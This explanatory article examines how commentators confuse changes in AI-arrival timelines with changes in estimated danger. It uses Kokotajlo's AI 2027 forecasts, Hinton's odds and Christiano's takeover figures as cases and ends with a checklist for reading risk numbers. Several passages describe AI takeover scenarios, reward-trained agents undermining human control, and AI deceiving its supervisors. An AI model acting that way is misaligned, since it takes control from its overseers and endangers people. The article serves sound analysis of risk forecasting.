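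In the tournament, estimates depended heavily on who took part. AI experts put the risk by 2100 almost six times as high as superforecasters did, and they also disagreed widely among themselves. The five best at reciprocal scoring had a median of 3%, a quarter of the median for all 30 AI experts. Replacing some AI specialists with economists and policy researchers could easily lower a panel's median, even if nobody became less worried.

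The experts' AGI dates are another reason for caution. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 46% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, though only five of them answered. LEAP's experts gave AGI about a 40% chance by the same year, despite almost four more years of rapid progress. Over that period, the Metaculus crowd moved its AGI dates much earlier, as did the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys between 2022 and 2023. The experts' slightly lower figure is more likely due to a different panel and a different definition than to a growing belief that AGI is far away. To learn whether experts' view of the danger changed, the Forecasting Research Institute would need to ask the 2022 respondents the same questions again, without adding a scenario.

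## Where has commentary treated a timeline change as a change in danger?

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had pushed back the date on which AI might destroy humanity. He had actually changed his forecast of when AI would be able to write software without human help. Most people learn about revised forecasts from headlines, which rarely have room to cover both timing and danger.

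### Kokotajlo's later dates, then earlier ones

Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development, outwits world leaders and wipes out the human race. In an alternative ending, governments intervene and humanity survives. By January 2026, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, expected automated coding to arrive later. The Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) had the subtitle "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End".

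Both outlets presented a later date for a coding milestone as a later date for doom, which would be right only if doom were certain to follow. The eWeek article is more careful than its subtitle, noting that the update does not predict if or when AI might destroy humanity and describing the worst risks as perhaps delayed, not gone. But it mixes reasons for expecting AI later with reasons for expecting it to be less powerful. For example, the policy researcher Andrea Castagna argues that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that have evolved over decades. That would still be true if superintelligence arrived tomorrow, so it bears on conditional risk, not the timeline.

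Some of the coverage also exaggerated the delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror compared the year its authors had once thought *most likely* with a new model's central prediction. The two can differ within a single forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on AGI arriving in 2027, 15% on each of the next two years, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. The same newspapers also took the model's default settings to reflect Kokotajlo's views, but they reflected those of his colleague Eli Lifland, who expects AGI later.

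Kokotajlo's own median estimates moved less. He defines AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly all mental work. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

| Forecast made | Median for automated coder | Median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 |
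| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | About mid 2029 |

The April 2026 row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reversed more than half of the delay. Kokotajlo now thought that the length of coding task AI could handle was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his bar for an automated coder from AI that could reliably do tasks that take people three years to AI that could do one-year tasks. Both are reasons to expect AI sooner, and neither concerns what it would do once it arrived.

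Neither revision came with a probability of catastrophe, so there is no evidence that Kokotajlo's conditional risk changed in January or April. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a podcast conversation with him, reports that he expects AI takeover and human extinction by default and puts 25–30% on a better future that depends on international coordination. There is no earlier or later estimate to compare this with. If his conditional risk stayed the same, the risk from AGI arriving by the end of 2030 fell in January, when he gave that arrival only about a 50% chance, and rose in April. The risk by 2100 would hardly have changed either time.

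Kokotajlo seems to think that a later date could make AI safer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he and five co-authors want to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. But their plan would also force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries, so we can't infer from it how much safer he thinks AI would be if it came later only because the technology proved difficult.

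The eWeek headline about "buying humanity time" is therefore defensible as a claim about preparation, since people have longer to get ready for AGI if it is further away. The extra time helps only if people use it to prepare, and by April the same forecasters had cut their estimate of the time left by about a year and a half.

A change in the question also complicates later comparisons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines, but it clarifies that the forecasters' dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The forecasters had not made this clear before, though some had already assumed it. Anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown would now give an earlier date even if their beliefs about the technology had not changed.

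### Hinton's odds

In December 2024, headlines reported that Geoffrey Hinton had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. "Shortening the odds" is a betting term for raising a probability, but a reader could easily take it to mean a shorter timeline. A forecaster who comes to expect AGI sooner can raise their estimate of the 30-year risk without thinking AI is any more dangerous than before.

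A change in the forecast period can have the same effect. Hinton has also been quoted as giving a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. At the same annual risk, 10% over 20 years becomes nearly 15% over 30, so a reader comparing two such figures would see the probability rise by about half even though the forecaster's view had not changed.

Hinton's other statements are also hard to compare. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a report on a conference session, says he estimated a 20% probability of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years and added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". These percentages don't show that his fear halved,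 because catastrophic harm is a broader category than extinction and Semafor gives no period for the 10%.

Semafor says that Hinton was echoing a comment made the day before by an Anthropic alignment scientist, apparently Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. If Hinton also meant within a decade, he was giving the same 10% as his 20-year figure for half the time, so his worry about the near future would have grown. Without knowing how likely Hinton thought AI was to arrive in any of these periods, we can't tell how much of the difference between his estimates comes from expecting AI sooner and how much from thinking it more dangerous.

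### Christiano's "high risk"

Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and call the shots, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, described Christiano's message as one about "our rapidly collapsing safety timeline", a phrase that conflates date and danger.

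The 2023 figure below comes from *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, and the figures for September 2026 come from a footnote in Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026).

| When | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover | No end date | 22% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
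| November 2026, lecture | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | Three years | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026, interview | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

The 2023 figure has no end date and the later ones do, so the later ones can be lower and still reflect much greater alarm. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* gives Christiano's 2023 timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If we treat the 22% as his conditional risk at the time, those timelines imply a risk of about 3% from AI arriving by 2030. By September 2026 he put the risk at 15% for the three years to September 2029, between four and five times as much.

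An earlier expected arrival date for powerful AI could explain the whole increase. The 15% is still below the 22% ceiling, and he would reach 15% with an unchanged conditional risk if he now gave powerful AI about a 68% chance of arriving within three years.

The November figures are harder to explain by date alone. He told Patel there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Multiplying that by 22% gives only 7%, less than the risk of well over 10% that he saw at full speed. However, the 22% allowed for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. In 2023 he had also guessed that, with no such effort, the AI systems people build would take over with a probability of about 50%. He put eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90% if nobody ever made an effort. Full speed lies between realistic efforts and none, so the conditional risk above 30% implied by the November figures fits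 what he already believed.

The coin flip points to a higher conditional risk still. If the chance of superintelligence were one in three each year, it would be about 70% over three years. A 50% risk of takeover in that time would then mean a conditional risk of about 71%, above his 50% guess from 2023 but below the 80–90%. He also warned in 2023 that he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next, so these numbers are too loose to establish that he now thinks AI is more dangerous.

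His reasons are more informative. In 2023 he said he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be. In September 2026 he expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence they built without more robust alignment. Companies were training AI agents to get as much reward as they could, and recent incidents suggested to him that this could lead the agents to undermine human control. He also thought that using AI to do AI research could speed up progress enormously, making alignment harder to solve and failure more harmful. He had therefore come to see powerful AI as both closer and more dangerous. Commentators were right to report that he saw greater danger, but they could not have learned this from the three-year window.

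The difference between the September and November one-year figures may be smaller than it looks. Constantin put the risk "at about 10%" in the headline, but Christiano's words were "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If he was thinking in orders of magnitude, anything above about 3%, including his 4% from September, is nearer to 10% than to 1%. If his estimate did rise, it was probably mainly because he expected AI to arrive sooner. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and to METR's evidence on the pace of progress.

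Wells's subtitle attributed to a top AI researcher the view that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had said that a takeover was about as likely as not at full speed, that many people would be reasonably likely to die in one, and that an AI accident was the most likely way for most of the audience to die. The most likely cause of death can still be improbable, since it only has to be more likely than any other single cause. In 2023 he gave an 11% chance that takeover would kill most people within ten years of powerful AI, half of his 22% for takeover itself. Applying the same proportion to a 50% chance of takeover gives about a 25% chance that it kills most people.

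People can also mistake a change in danger for a change in date. A machine-written wiki attributes Joe Carlsmith's increase from 5% to over 10% to faster AI progress, but Carlsmith's own explanation was that his earlier estimate of the conditional risk had been too low. A reader who doubted that AI was speeding up would have no reason to take the higher figure seriously, and would not learn Carlsmith's argument for it from the wiki.

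### When a later or earlier date does change the danger

Commentators can reasonably infer a change in danger from a change in date if they explain how one affects the other. Nathan Young, whose estimated chance of catastrophe apparently fell from 5% to about 1%, gave later AGI as one reason. Young wrote that forecasters seemed to be moving their dates later, which made governments more likely to have substantial time to regulate AI as it grew, and AI less likely to make up half the economy before governments were ready.

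This is a claim about conditional risk, and a critic can test it by asking whether governments would use the extra time. Anyone who became less worried for this reason in January 2026 should have become somewhat more worried in April, when the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. Young's other reasons, such as the public's growing dislike of AI, don't depend on the date in the same way, and Young did not say how much of the fall each one explained. More time can also bring new dangers. Young thought that AI development 20 years earlier would have been safer in one respect, because the US and Europe would have dominated it.

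A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made the reverse argument in 2023, when reviewing 2019 interviews in which AI researchers explained why they were fairly optimistic. One researcher had said that a concerted effort could reduce the risk, and the commenter replied that this seemed less likely now that timelines were shorter. Another researcher expected the field to solve the safety problems eventually, and the commenter asked whether it was anywhere near on track to do so in time. Both replies are sound, because the original optimism depended on having years to work. They show that conditional risk should rise, but not by how much. Another participant in the discussion, who was less worried, thought the arguments for doom made it plausible but nowhere near certain.

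A mechanism can be correct but have too small an effect to support a headline. At McAleese's guess of one percentage point for each year of alignment research, the AI Futures Project's shift of a year and a half in April 2026 would raise conditional risk by about 1.5 points. Someone who thinks governments need exactly one more year to agree on a treaty might see a much larger change in risk from the same shift, but that argument needs evidence about the treaty as well as about the pace of AI.

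### Urgency without greater danger

An earlier date can also be bad news when conditional risk has not changed. Suppose AGI is certain to come, carries a 20% risk of immediately killing everyone whenever it does, and is now due in 2035 instead of 2060. Humanity's chance of surviving AGI is the same as before, but a pensioner who expects to live until 2050 now faces a 20% risk instead of none. A child who expects to live until 2100 still faces a 20% risk, but would lose 25 more years of life if AGI killed everyone.

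Christiano's remark about his audience, which Gibbs (2026) made the headline of *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, is a claim of this kind. Whether it is true depends partly on how many listeners will live to see powerful AI. Suppose a listener has a 20% chance of dying of heart disease, the leading alternative, and a 25% chance of being killed by powerful AI if they live to see it. If they have a 60% chance of living to see it, their risk of dying from AI is 15%, and heart disease is the more likely cause of death. If that chance rises to 90%, their risk from AI is 22.5%, and AI becomes the more likely cause even though it is no more dangerous.

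The expected arrival date also matters to people who plan by date. A government that needs five years to set up an AI inspectorate should act differently if it expects AGI in four years than if it expects AGI in 40, even if it thinks AGI would be equally dangerous in both cases.

*AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) takes this reasoning further. Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause in AI development, argues that the headline date should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, not the median, because the whole world is at stake. In January 2026, Colbourn read the forecasts as putting that date at the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Colbourn says that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing that year, humanity would be doing far more than it is doing about AI.

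This is a good argument when the goal is to set a deadline. Suppose a treaty would remove the danger if it took effect before AGI, and AGI without the treaty would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. A treaty that takes effect on the median forecast date for AGI has a 50% chance of being too late, which leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe. One that takes effect on the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving leaves a 2% risk. Planners who aim for the median date accept five times the risk, perhaps without realizing it.

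The argument still needs an estimate of the danger, which the date doesn't supply. Marcus Abramovitch replied that the chance of AGI that year was at most 10%, and that the chance of doom given AGI was also at most 10%. Multiplying these puts the risk from AGI arriving in 2026 at no more than 1%. Colbourn leans towards the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, which would make the risk nearly 10% if the chance of AGI were 10%. If the two agreed on that chance, almost all of their disagreement would be about danger, and changing the headline date would not settle it. Abramovitch still considers AI risk among the most important things to work on.

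Another critic, fergusq, objected to the definition of AGI behind the forecasts, which included Metaculus's easier question. That question's tests include a school mathematics exam and a video game. fergusq argued that developers could train a single network to pass them without making it good at anything else, let alone AI research. Colbourn replied that nobody seemed to be doing this, and that a single system able to pass all the tests would be general enough to do much more. But Colbourn accepted that the ability that matters most for extinction is doing AI research as well as the top companies' staff. fergusq recommended forecasting that ability directly, which is close to what the AI Futures Project does with its automated coder.

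Headlining an early date also has a drawback that Colbourn does not discuss. If 2026 ends without AGI, many people will remember a 10% forecast as a failed prediction, even though it gave a 90% chance of that outcome. The *AI 2027* team had stressed their uncertainty several times and still had to explain in January 2026 that they had never been confident of 2027. A headline that gave both the 10% date and the median would be harder to misread.

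### Questions to ask when a risk figure has moved

1. What is the event, and by when? Takeover, extinction and "catastrophic harm" can have very different probabilities, and a figure without an end date can't show urgency.
2. Did the earlier figure cover the same event and the same period? A 20-year risk and a 30-year risk can differ even if the forecaster has learned nothing.
3. Are both numbers of the same kind and from the same person? A most likely year is not a median, and the default setting of a model may reflect a colleague's view.
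4. What does the forecast assume about people's behaviour? A risk "at full speed" leaves out the chance that governments or companies slow down.
5. Have the panel, the scoring or the method of combining answers changed?
6. How likely did the forecaster think AGI was by that date before the change? If the new risk is higher than the old risk divided by that probability, earlier arrival alone probably can't explain it.
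7. Is there a figure for a second date? A near-date risk that has grown by a much larger factor than a far-date one suggests a shorter timeline.
8. Would the forecaster's reason still matter if the arrival date had stayed the same? Faster progress on coding tasks mostly would not, but an AI system that deceives its supervisors would.
9. If someone claims that the new date changes the danger, what is the mechanism, and how many percentage points is it worth?
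10. What decision depends on the answer? Someone choosing when to act needs the by-date risk. Someone deciding whether AI has become safer to build needs the conditional risk, and should not accept the by-date figure in its place.
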